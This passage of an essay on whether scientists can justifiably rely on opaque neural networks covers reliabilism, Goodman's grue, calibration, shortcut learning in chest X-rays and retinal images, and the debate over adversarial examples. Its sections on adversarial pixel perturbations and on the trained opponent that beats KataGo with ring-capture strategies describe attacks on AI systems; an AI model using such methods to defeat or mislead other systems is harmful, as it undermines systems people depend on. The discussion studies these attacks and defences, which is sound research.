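Their theory is a response to a problem Paul Humphreys raised about computers in science. Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which Durán and Formanek take to be the steps that justify its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know them all, given human limits. This can happen because the computer discards the steps before anyone can see them, or because the steps are all available but too numerous to check. Someone who knows the hardware well could follow every step of a program that prints one line of text, but nobody could do this for a weather simulation.

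A trained network is opaque in a further way, because nobody can say what general rules it has learned or where those rules stop applying, even though anyone can read its weights (Duede, 2022, *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*). Meteorologists, by contrast, know which equations their simulation solves, even though they can't follow each calculation. A patient person could work through AlphaZero's evaluation of a position by hand and still not know why it favours the queen retreat to c1.

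### Telescopes, litmus and mathematicians

The best argument for relying on such a system is that we already rely on many things we can't follow. People recognize a friend's face without being able to say how. Duede notes that alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH, and that Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not explain how they magnified. Physicists accept theorems on the word of mathematicians whose proofs they can't follow. If all these people were justified, justification doesn't generally require following the reasoning, and we would need a special reason to require it for networks. A concept in M − H could give justified predictions once someone had established that predictions made with it were usually right.

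Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning but argues that the reasons for relying on instruments or experts don't justify it. Some instruments use a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas, which frees others, until there is enough charge to measure. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure whose principles people know. Duede argues that a neural network belongs to neither group, because its output depends on a learned function rather than a direct causal link to the world, and nobody knows the principles behind that function.

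The point about causes seems too strong. When a spectrometer feeds a network, a chain of causes does run from the mineral to the output, and real samples shaped the weights during training. A better reason to treat a network differently from a lens is that we can learn more about new cases by testing a lens than by testing a network. A lens that magnifies a ship will also magnify a planet, because glass bends the light from both in the same way. A network may do well on 1,000 inputs and fail on another that we see as similar. In *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, Buijsman and Durán (2024) mention image classifiers that become highly inaccurate when familiar objects appear at an unusual angle.

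Duede argues that a physicist may rely on a mathematician's reputation only because it indicates that there is a proof other mathematicians can examine. Even if a network has reasons for its outputs, nobody can examine them. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, adds that scientists trust colleagues partly because colleagues can take responsibility for their claims, which a program cannot do. A system that writes out its reasons would be more like an expert if those reasons actually produced its answer.

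But some human experts can't explain their judgments either. In a standard philosophical example, chick sexers sort day-old chicks into males and females without being able to say how they do it. A farmer can still rely on them because the farmer can count their mistakes once the chicks grow up. It is hard to see why a similar record could never justify relying on an AI's judgments about minerals.

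Duede would reply that a network's record is less informative than it looks. Two networks can score equally well on a test and then behave differently in use, and unusual cases may be more common in the world than in the test data. Duede expects experiments on the networks themselves to provide better support, though such experiments are still at an early stage. These are good reasons to be careful about applying a record to new cases, but they don't show that the record is no evidence at all.

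### A clairvoyant with no track record

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who is a completely reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has the power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York, and he is right. Under Goldman's simple formula, the belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thought the belief was irrational because, from Norman's own point of view, it was no better than a hunch.

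A laboratory that has tested 500 vorn samples is in a better position than Norman. Suppose he had written down 500 such beliefs and checked each one against the newspapers. Most people would then let him rely on the next one, even though he still wouldn't know how he did it. So the original Norman is missing evidence that his power is reliable, but he doesn't need to know how it works. This supports Durán and Formanek's change to Goldman's theory.

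The change makes the theory more vulnerable to Goodman's riddle, though. On the simple version, a prediction about the next vorn sample is justified if the network is reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. If we also need evidence of reliability, we have to infer future successes from past ones, and 500 successes before *t* fit the hypothesis that the network is right before *t* and wrong afterwards just as well as the hypothesis that it is always right. The reliabilist can say what makes a prediction justified without solving the riddle, but needs some solution to find out which predictions are justified.

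### When a good score is not enough

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends a broader version of computational reliabilism, in which reliability is a propensity to give true results across an appropriate range of cases. A good track record is only part of the evidence for it. Durán's main example is a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It achieved an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result was not just memorization.

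Durán still denies that the network's output justified Wu and Zhang in believing that anyone was a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network used nothing that researchers know about crime. Durán groups the signs of reliability into technical performance, the use of accepted scientific knowledge, and scrutiny by the relevant communities, and Wu and Zhang had evidence only of technical performance.

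The verdict is surely right, but a reliabilist could reach it more simply. Durán doubts that the network would do as well on larger and more varied collections of photographs. If it didn't, it was never reliable in the relevant sense. If it kept succeeding on every collection, a reliabilist could hardly call its predictions unjustified, though there would still be strong moral reasons not to act on them.

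Durán's second group of signs creates a difficulty for unfamiliar concepts, because a program that only analyses data, without using accepted theories and concepts, is in Durán's view at a "justificatory disadvantage". This disadvantage is almost unavoidable for a concept in M − H, since science has no theories about it yet. Durán allows that researchers can make up for it later, for example by running clinical trials of a drug the program proposes, but acknowledges that this moves the reliability from the program to the people who assess its output. In this form, computational reliabilism favours familiar concepts, much as Goodman's theory does.

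*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) raises a different difficulty, that an artefact's reliability depends on its internal features, while Durán's signs are meant to be external to the algorithm. We can learn that a thermometer works without looking inside it, but it works because of how mercury expands. A network's reliability presumably also depends on what happens inside it, so external evidence can show that the network has been reliable without showing what would make it unreliable.

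### Which process?

A success rate belongs to a type of process, and the process that produces any belief belongs to many types at once. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and sees a maple tree. The process that leads her to believe it is a maple is a visual process, a process of judging trees by their leaves, and, because the window is solid, a process of identifying trees behind solid obstacles. The first type is fairly reliable, the second may be more so, and the third is generally unreliable. Until we know which type matters, reliabilism doesn't determine whether her belief is justified.

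AlphaZero's judgments raise the same problem. Suppose it judges that White is winning in a certain position. The position is closed, which means that locked pawns block many of the lines along which pieces could move. White's opponent also plays in a way that AlphaZero never met in its games against itself. Someone has checked its earlier judgments of this kind, with these invented results:

| Process that produced the judgment | Judgments checked | Correct |
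|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 10,000 | 96% |
| AlphaZero in closed positions | 1,000 | 85% |
| AlphaZero against opponents unlike itself | 200 | 70% |
| AlphaZero in closed positions against opponents unlike itself | 10 | 90% |

All four descriptions are accurate. If a justified belief must come from a process that is right at least 90% of the time, this belief is justified under the descriptions in the first and last rows and unjustified under the other two. We could also describe the process so narrowly that it covers only this one judgment. Its success rate would then be 0% or 100%, and "justified" would just mean "true". The third row is realistic, since people have beaten superhuman Go programs with plans that strong human players would easily have stopped.

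Conee and Feldman insist that a solution must select the relevant type by some principle, rather than case by case to get the desired verdicts. They think the prospects are "worse than bleak". Appealing to the natural kind a process belongs to doesn't seem to single out one type, because a single act of seeing is an electrochemical process, an organic process and a perceptual process, all of which look like natural kinds. Lyons, in *Algorithm and Parameters*, proposes a more exact rule, which classifies a mental process by its complete algorithm and the psychological variables that affect how it runs. AlphaZero runs the same network and search on every position, so if we extend the rule to it, a closed position is only a different input and the first row is the relevant one. That answer is principled, but a player who knew the position was closed would be unwise to bet as if the chance were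 96%.

Choosing a row means choosing which predicate to project, so Goodman's question about emeralds applies to processes too. Call a judgment "zerb" if AlphaZero makes it before *t* or a beginner makes it after *t*. Every judgment in the first row is zerb, so zerb judgments also have a 96% record. Nobody would trust the beginner on that basis, but the record alone doesn't explain why not. The reliabilist needs an explanation from another view, such as that AlphaZero and the beginner share no mechanism. To help choose between the more sensible rows, someone could also give AlphaZero pairs of positions that differ only in whether the pawns are locked, and see whether its success rate changes.

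Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. The last row is the narrowest here, but ten cases are too few to be reliable. As in the marble model, we can combine it with a broader row by treating the broader rate as ten imaginary cases. Starting from 70%, we have 7 imaginary successes and 9 real ones out of 20 cases, which gives 80%. Starting from 85%, we get 87.5%. The two estimates are now 7.5 points apart instead of 15, and more real cases would bring them closer. The choice of description therefore matters most when the narrow record is short, as it usually is for a new concept.

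The same difficulty arises outside chess. Buijsman and Durán concede that computational reliabilism doesn't determine the range of cases for which a model is reliable. They describe a network that replaced part of a climate model and predicted well on its test data, but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 kelvins, which was outside the range of its training data. AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold, has had fewer failures of this kind. According to a study they quote, this is because the library of known structures for single protein domains is essentially complete, so few new proteins are very different from the training examples.

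### Knowing when to defer

An overall success rate also hides differences between individual predictions. A system can reveal some of these by attaching a confidence to each one. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% come true. In symbols, for every confidence level *c* that it uses,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = c) = c.$$

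Calibration can help a person decide when to defer to a network without knowing how it reaches its answers. Suppose a doctor reads 1,000 scans and gets 800 right. A calibrated network is 90% confident about 600 of the scans and 60% confident about the other 400, so it gets 540 + 240 = 780 right. The doctor is better overall. But if the doctor is right 80% of the time in both groups, the best policy is to follow the network on the first 600 scans and the doctor on the rest, which gives 540 + 320 = 860 correct answers.

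The policy fails if the doctor and the network find the same scans easy. Suppose the doctor gets 552 of the first 600 right and 248 of the other 400, which is still 800 in total. Deferring to the network on the first group then gives 540 + 248 = 788, which is worse than the doctor does alone. The doctor therefore needs to know their own record in each group as well as the network's.

A calibrated system can also be useless. If half of all mineral samples dissolve, a network that assigns every sample a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but we can't use it to distinguish the samples that will dissolve from those that won't. The generality problem also returns, because a system calibrated on one set of cases may not be calibrated on another. AlphaZero learned to estimate results from games against itself, so a position that it rates as slightly better for White might be an easy win against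 a beginner. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that modern image classifiers were often overconfident, and that adjusting a single number corrected most of the calibration error. But researchers choose that number using held-out data, and it may be wrong for other kinds of cases.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes accept reasoning they don't follow even when its source has no track record. In 2026, AI systems produced new proofs in a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify. Such a proof may depend on an idea that no human has recorded, as a prediction about the next vorn sample does.

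Lean checks that every step of a proof follows from axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so a proof that passes is no less certain if the AI's other 999 attempts failed. People don't have to understand the proof, but they still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant to prove and that the checker works. The part of Lean that everything depends on is fairly small. In Duede's terms, the chain of trust ends with a proof that can be examined at every step, even if a machine examines it.

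Induction has no such checker, because its conclusions go beyond the evidence. Lean could verify that if all vorn samples contain exposed carbonate, and all samples with exposed carbonate dissolve, then the next vorn sample will dissolve. But it could not verify either assumption for untested samples. The nearest thing to a checker is putting the sample in acid, but then we no longer need the prediction.

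Chess is an intermediate case. The rules determine the result of best play from every position, and computers have fully calculated that result for positions with up to seven pieces. In those positions, we can check AlphaZero's judgment as strictly as we can check a proof. In most middlegames the calculation is too long, so we have to rely on AlphaZero's record.

### Success without understanding

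Scientists may want to understand why an event will happen, even when they have a justified prediction of it. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, discusses 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather. The networks used almost no meteorological knowledge, and their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading European model. Suppose someone learns from these networks that there will be a storm on Thursday. Beisbart argues that to understand why, the person must have a largely correct explanation, accept it for good reasons and be able to reason with it, for example by working out what would have happened if the air had been drier.

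Beisbart restates the network's prediction as an argument with two premises. The first is that today's measurements have certain values, and the second is that later weather depends on those values in the way the network's function specifies. The conclusion is that there will be a storm. A good record of predictions supports the second premise. But that premise doesn't state a known law or describe a recognizable cause or mechanism, so we can't tell whether the network contains an explanation. A simulation built on the equations of fluid flow does contain one, even if nobody can follow its steps. Beisbart also considers a network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation from the orbits of the planets. He describes this result as "explanation in, explanation out" because the network's designers had already built in Newton's second and third laws.

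Opaque models can still contribute to explanations. Knüsel and Baumberger ran a machine-learning model of global temperature with and without human influence on the climate, and it reproduced the observed warming only with that influence. This is evidence that human influence caused the warming, but only for someone who already has reason to think the model omits no other important cause.

The storm forecast may still be justified despite this. Buijsman and Durán discuss separately whether we may believe a model's predictions and whether the model explains anything. History supports this separation, since Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from their records without knowing what causes eclipses. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), also by Duede, adds that opacity does little harm when scientists use a network only to suggest hypotheses, because they will test those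 by other means. A good track record could therefore justify even the predictions of Boge's Actually Smart Hans, though researchers still couldn't build a theory on what the network had found.

Justification and understanding are harder to separate when conditions change. Durán mentions a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted pneumonia risk and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This matched the hospital records because doctors had been giving those patients more intensive care. If a hospital had sent such patients home because of the prediction, they would have lost the care that had helped them recover. The model's success rate on those records could not have revealed this danger, but a doctor who knew why the patients had recovered would have seen it immediately. A trial that sent some patients home would also have revealed it, but some of them might have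 died.

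## Can a feature predict well and still be an artefact?

A doctor could have seen why it was dangerous to act on the pneumonia model's predictions about asthma, but no doctor can see the danger when a network relies on a pattern that people can't see. A strict reliabilist can accept such a pattern as long as it keeps predicting correctly. On the natural-kinds and experimental views, the pattern may still be an artefact of the processing, and if so, it may fail as soon as the method changes.

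Much of the evidence about invisible patterns comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. In a case that Buckner describes, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph by amounts too small to see, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes exploit patterns that occur in ordinary photographs and help to classify them. Many researchers had suspected instead that networks had fitted random noise in their training images.

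### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider images *x* with a label *y* that is either +1 or −1, say for dogs and cats. A feature *f* gives each image a number, scaled so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is "*ρ*-useful", for some *ρ* greater than 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images and their labels. Dogs then tend to score above zero and cats below. The feature is "*γ*-robustly useful", for some *γ* greater than 0, if it remains useful after an attacker has altered every image in the most damaging way allowed:

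$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma.$$

Here Δ(*x*) is the set of changes *δ* that the attacker may make to *x*, usually all changes below a certain size. A non-robust feature is clearly useful on unaltered images but fails the second condition even when *γ* = 0.

Suppose two features each have a usefulness of 0.6, and the attacker can shift the first by 0.2 and the second by 1. Under attack, the first still averages 0.4, but the second averages −0.4 and so points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training does not favour the first, because the two are equally useful on unaltered images.

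Researchers choose Δ(*x*) to cover changes that people don't notice. Whether a feature counts as non-robust therefore depends on human eyesight, and a non-robust feature may or may not be real.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, to test whether non-robust features carry information about ordinary photographs. They assigned each training photograph to a new class, altered its pixels slightly until an ordinary network put it in that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the images looked like dogs labelled "frog", cats labelled "deer" and so on. They then trained a new network on only these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

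If the alterations had been meaningless, the new network should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3% when the researchers chose the new classes at random. In a harder version, they relabelled every class as the next one on the list, so all dogs became "frogs". A network that learned from what people can see would then call ordinary dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong, but the new network scored 43.7%. A normally trained network scored 95.3%. With larger photographs in nine classes, the scores were 87.9% with random classes, 64.4% with shifted classes and 96.6% with normal training.

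In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. They started with a network trained on images under constant attack, which discourages reliance on such features. For each training photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same response as the original in this robust network's last hidden layer. A new network, trained normally on the adjusted images, classified 85.4% of unaltered test photographs correctly, and 48.2% after a weak attack. A network trained normally on the original photographs scored 4.5% after the same attack.

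Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about ten points, probably mostly for some reason other than the loss of the non-robust features. The researchers built a control set of images in the same way from an ordinary network. This set should have kept the non-robust features, but accuracy still fell to 87.7%.

### What the replies and later experiments changed

The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019, with answers from the original team. Eric Wallace objected that the new network in the wrong-label experiment had merely copied the old one, which had trained on correct labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answer in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had a kind of copying in mind. They seem right to argue that the new network could only have picked up the old one's features from the tiny alterations, and that those features would not have helped it with ordinary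 photographs unless they were predictive there.

Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some adversarial examples contain no such features. Nakkiran altered images so that one network misclassified them while ten others still classified them correctly. These attacks nearly always fooled the target network but hardly ever fooled a freshly trained one. When Nakkiran repeated the wrong-label experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% when the experiment used a standard attack of the same size. So these alterations exploited quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples can't be bugs.

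In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiments on CIFAR-10 and again found that networks can learn from wrong-looking labels. They report that many of the weakest successful attacks exploit quirks of one network, while stronger attacks mostly manipulate non-robust features. When they slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured images that exploited these quirks, the network returned to the right answer about 86% of the time, whereas images from a standard attack kept their false label 95% of the time.

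Crawford and colleagues also found that the second experiment had not removed all the non-robust features. Under a stronger attack, a network trained on the supposedly robust images got only 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for a network trained under attack.

Li, Wang and colleagues dispute the interpretation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They argue that a truly useful feature should help under many ways of learning, not only when a network learns from labels. To test this, they also trained networks on other tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, and checked how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79% of the performance of ordinary images under every method, while non-robust features kept as little as 31%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of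 learning.

That standard seems too strict. A faint line in a spectrum can identify an element without helping to fill in a missing part of the spectrum. The features also came from networks that learned from labels, so it isn't surprising that they were best suited to predicting labels. Still, the result shows that these features are much more specialized than the word "real" suggests.

Some non-robust features may also be less alien than they look. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that many respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained a network on images where only non-robust features were useful, then tested it on images meant to contain only robust ones. It scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 11% to 14% in a stricter version. But they made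 the test images with a method that, as Crawford and colleagues found, fails to remove all non-robust features, so part of this small overlap between the two kinds of feature may come from those leftovers.

### Grue in pixels

Nakkiran also criticizes the definition itself. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. To see how, take a robust feature *f* and define

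$$g(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an image that could occur naturally,}\\ -f(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On natural photographs, *g* is exactly as useful as *f*, but a tiny artificial alteration can reverse *g*. Goodman built "grue" from "green" in the same way, using the condition "examined before *t*" instead of "could occur naturally".

We can separate *f* from *g* today by altering an image, without waiting for a future date. Requiring robustness therefore rules out some grue-like features that accuracy alone lets through. But someone must judge which images are similar, which brings back Quine's reliance on an inborn sense of similarity. Requiring robustness also doesn't rule out the original "grue", because altering a few pixels in a photograph of an emerald doesn't change when anyone first examined the stone.

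In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for less artificial cases of features that are both useful and non-robust. Goh found none among simple linear features that separate trucks from frogs, but showed two ways to build one.

An ensemble combines many weak, fragile features. Suppose 100 uncorrelated features each have a usefulness of 0.05. If we add them up and divide by 10, which brings the variance back to 1, the result has a usefulness of 0.5, ten times that of each feature. But the combination is no harder to attack, because an attacker who could shift any one feature by 1 can shift the combination by about 1 by spreading the same total change over all of them.

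A containment is a mixture of a useful, robust feature and a useless, fragile one. For example, it might combine 0.8 of a robust feature that has a usefulness of 0.8 with 0.6 of an uncorrelated feature that predicts nothing and that an attacker can shift by 5. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.64, and the attacker can shift it by about 3. It therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its usefulness comes from the robust feature and nearly all its fragility comes from the other.

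Buckner suggests that science might keep ensembles but has little reason to keep containments, since a better feature is always available. Buckner describes ensembles as robust, but Goh's are not. Engstrom and colleagues point out that containments can't explain the wrong-label experiment. With containments, the attack would have changed only the useless part and left the useful part tied to the wrong class, so the new network would have failed on ordinary photographs.

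### Signal, noise and artefacts

The wrong-label experiment is good evidence that some invisible features are not noise. Buckner warns that they aren't necessarily signal either, because artefacts are a third possibility. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps to show where the light sources are and how bright. But its shape and colour depend largely on the lens, and nobody standing in the scene would see it.

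The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, the sum of the first *n* waves is

$$S_n(x)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}.$$

This sum overshoots just after each upward jump. With 5 waves, it peaks at about 1.18, 0.31 from the jump. With 100 waves, the peak is 0.016 from the jump but still about 1.18 high. Adding more waves moves the peak closer to the jump but never removes it. An engineer can use the overshoot in a pressure record to find when a valve opened, but reading the maximum pressure from it would give a figure about 18% too high.

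Buckner doesn't conclude that we should discard every feature people can't see. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and see striking patterns in plumage that looks dull to us. Those patterns are real, and a biologist who dismissed them might never understand a mating display. A network's features could also be real patterns that we can't see, or they could be artefacts like the lens flare.

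Artefacts are harder to identify because, according to Buckner, what counts as one depends on our purposes. Engineers often define artefacts as unintended or unwanted effects of processing. But J. J. Abrams wanted the lens flares in his first *Star Trek* film, so Buckner doesn't count them as artefacts there. A viewer who took one for a weapon's beam would still be mistaken.

Where a pattern comes from doesn't depend on whether we want it. Abrams's flares came from lenses, or from a computer imitating them, regardless of what he wanted. Our purpose determines what we are studying, and therefore whether we count the pattern as an artefact. The faint line that a museum's lamp leaves in mineral spectra is an artefact for a mineralogist, but it would be the signal for someone trying to identify which museum had supplied each spectrum.

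On this understanding, artefacts can be projectible within limits. Lens flares will keep indicating light sources as long as people use similar lenses. The results of Ilyas and colleagues are compatible with this, because their training and test photographs came from the same collection. If people tended to photograph ships and frogs with different cameras, a trace of the camera would help predict the class in both sets.

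### Do protein networks rely on such features?

Buckner speculates that the interaction fingerprints in proteins may resemble non-robust features in being complex, spread across the whole input, predictive and beyond human understanding. He takes the term from work by Gainza and colleagues, which fits this description poorly. That work deals mainly with how proteins bind to other molecules, not how they fold, and its fingerprints describe small patches of a protein's surface by their shape, charge and other familiar properties. In 2023 the same group used such fingerprints to design proteins that bind to four chosen targets, including the coronavirus spike protein, and confirmed the binding in the laboratory. These fingerprints therefore pass Buckner's test of causal control, at least for binding.

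AlphaFold's early success also owed a lot to a pattern biologists already understood. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across related proteins are probably close to each other.

The evidence for fragility is better. In 2021 Jha and colleagues replaced a few amino acids with chemically similar ones, which usually barely changes a protein's shape. For some proteins, the shape that the network RoseTTAFold predicted changed drastically. More recently, Masters and colleagues found the opposite fault in AlphaFold 3 and similar networks. They replaced every amino acid in the pocket where a protein holds the molecule ATP, which should have prevented binding, but the networks still placed ATP there. The networks may have learned where ATP usually sits in proteins of that family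 without learning what holds it in place.

So some features of protein networks predict well on natural proteins but fail on altered ones, as Buckner suspected. This doesn't show that the networks owe their accuracy to features humans can't understand, and much of what we know about AlphaFold suggests they don't.

### An X-ray model that recognized the hospital

Medicine has some of the clearest cases of shortcuts, which work on training and test data but fail once their accidental link with the target is broken. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where only about 1% did. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

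In the study, a network could identify the institution an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. It may have used the metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right. Knowing the institution helps prediction a great deal in these data. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every other patient would have an AUROC of 0.861.

Unlike grue, which fits every emerald examined so far, "comes from Mount Sinai" had thousands of counterexamples in the training data, because about two-thirds of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed no pneumonia. The shortcut helped only on average. The researchers could therefore have exposed it without new patients by measuring accuracy separately within each institution, where knowing the institution doesn't help.

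A reliabilist would have caught the problem by assessing the right type of process, since "reads X-rays from a new hospital" has a worse record than "reads X-rays". An experimenter could have covered the markers or X-rayed the same patients on both hospitals' machines. Someone looking for a mechanism would have noticed that a metal marker has nothing to do with an infected lung, but only after learning that the network used it. Preferring simpler features would not have helped, because a marker in the corner of an image is much easier to describe than pneumonia.

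Entrenchment would not have helped either. Doctors have long made predictions from where a patient comes from, and are often right to do so. The predicate was therefore well entrenched, but it was the wrong one for a test meant to examine the lungs.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported in 2021 that networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays still had similar faults. The networks' AUROCs were above 0.99 on X-rays from familiar sources but fell below 0.8 on those from new ones.

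### Rings on the Go board

The X-ray network was no better than the experts it was meant to help, but Go programs are far better than any human player and still have a concept that fails badly. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, so players must constantly judge which groups are safe. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

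Before each move, KataGo looks ahead by examining positions, and each examination is called a visit. With 4,096 visits it is stronger than the best humans, but the attacker beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games. Even with ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet human amateurs can beat the attacker. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help.

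KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later version of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new attackers:

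| Defence | Attacker's wins at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three attackers used rings again, in slightly different shapes. The defences did make attacks require more compute, and the two that involved training against specific attacks worked well against those attacks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes fairly little compute, but that none of their defences stops a new one.

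One hypothesis, from KataGo's developer, is that the network learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which works for ordinary groups but not for larger ones. For example, a rule that passes information from stone to stone might count the same empty points twice when the stones form a ring. The developer suspected the convolutional design, but the transformer has the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a more likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely encounter large rings under attack.

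This is much closer to grue. Call a group "sefe" if the network's rule classes it as safe. In the positions that arise when KataGo plays itself, sefe groups are nearly always safe, so millions of games support "sefe groups survive" about as well as "safe groups survive". But a group that forms a ring can be sefe without being safe. An opponent can make a ring, unlike the date in "grue", on purpose, and Wang and colleagues' attacker found the difference through search. This is an excellent example of the experimental view, although the search did not target any particular concept.

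The other views do less well. If the network did learn a local rule, that rule is probably shorter to describe than one that traces a whole ring, so simplicity would favour the wrong concept. Before 2022, a reliabilist would have seen an almost perfect record, but nobody had a record against opponents of this kind. In Go, the counterpart of a mechanism is the rule for capture. It settles whether a given ring is safe under attack, but someone has to suspect that the program is wrong before they think to check.

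Entrenchment gives the right answer here. Players have judged the safety of groups for centuries, so their concept overrides the network's when the two conflict. But always choosing the older concept would also have meant rejecting AlphaZero's queen retreat, so success with rings is only weak evidence for this rule.

### A person's sex in the retina

In 2018 Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from more than 280,000 patients. Among other things, it predicted a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not known this was possible, and when researchers later tested them, they did no better than chance. The case is valuable because the predictions were easy to check even though the cue was unknown.

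Korot and colleagues tested a similar network in 2021, and their results suggest that it used something in the fovea, the small pit at the centre of sharp vision. The network had trained on photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and was right 86.5% of the time on new photographs from that study. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. It was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, which can damage the feature the network seems to have used. A shortcut like the one in the X-ray case could arise if, for example, a clinic with an unusual camera had mostly male patients. But a network that relied on the camera should have done worse on the hospital's healthy eyes as well.

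In 2023, Delavari and colleagues studied images that highlighted the regions a network relied on and made 14 guesses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held up on a separate set of photographs, and five of those held up again on another. In the male eyes, the blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, was also darker. The researchers then taught these differences to 26 eye doctors, who became significantly better at telling male from female eyes.

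None of the five differences is in the fovea, so the two networks may have relied on different cues, or on many weak ones together. An average difference in vessel length can't explain an AUROC of 0.97 by itself. If the network combines dozens of such differences, its concept would be like one of Goh's ensembles, which people can learn one part at a time but can't easily use as a whole.

For about five years this was a real case of something close to Boge's Actually Smart Hans, because the network succeeded through features that no doctor had a concept for. The concept doesn't look like grue so far, because it carried over to healthy eyes at another hospital, and the place where it failed makes anatomical sense. A reliabilist could have trusted it for healthy eyes before anyone knew what it responded to. Researchers began to explain why it worked only by searching for anatomical differences,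 which is closer to the natural-kinds view, and nobody has yet identified the mechanism that makes the vessels differ. The doctors who now use these differences have started to give parts of the concept a record of human use, as the grandmasters did for AlphaZero's plans.

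## What can a blind test on new cases establish?

The network that tells male retinas from female ones worked on healthy eyes at a hospital that had supplied none of its training photographs, which gives some reason to trust it. Success on new cases is more convincing in a blind test, in which the predictors submit their predictions before any of them can know the outcomes. Biologists have run such a test, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), every two years since 1994. AlphaFold became well known through its results there.

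### How CASP works

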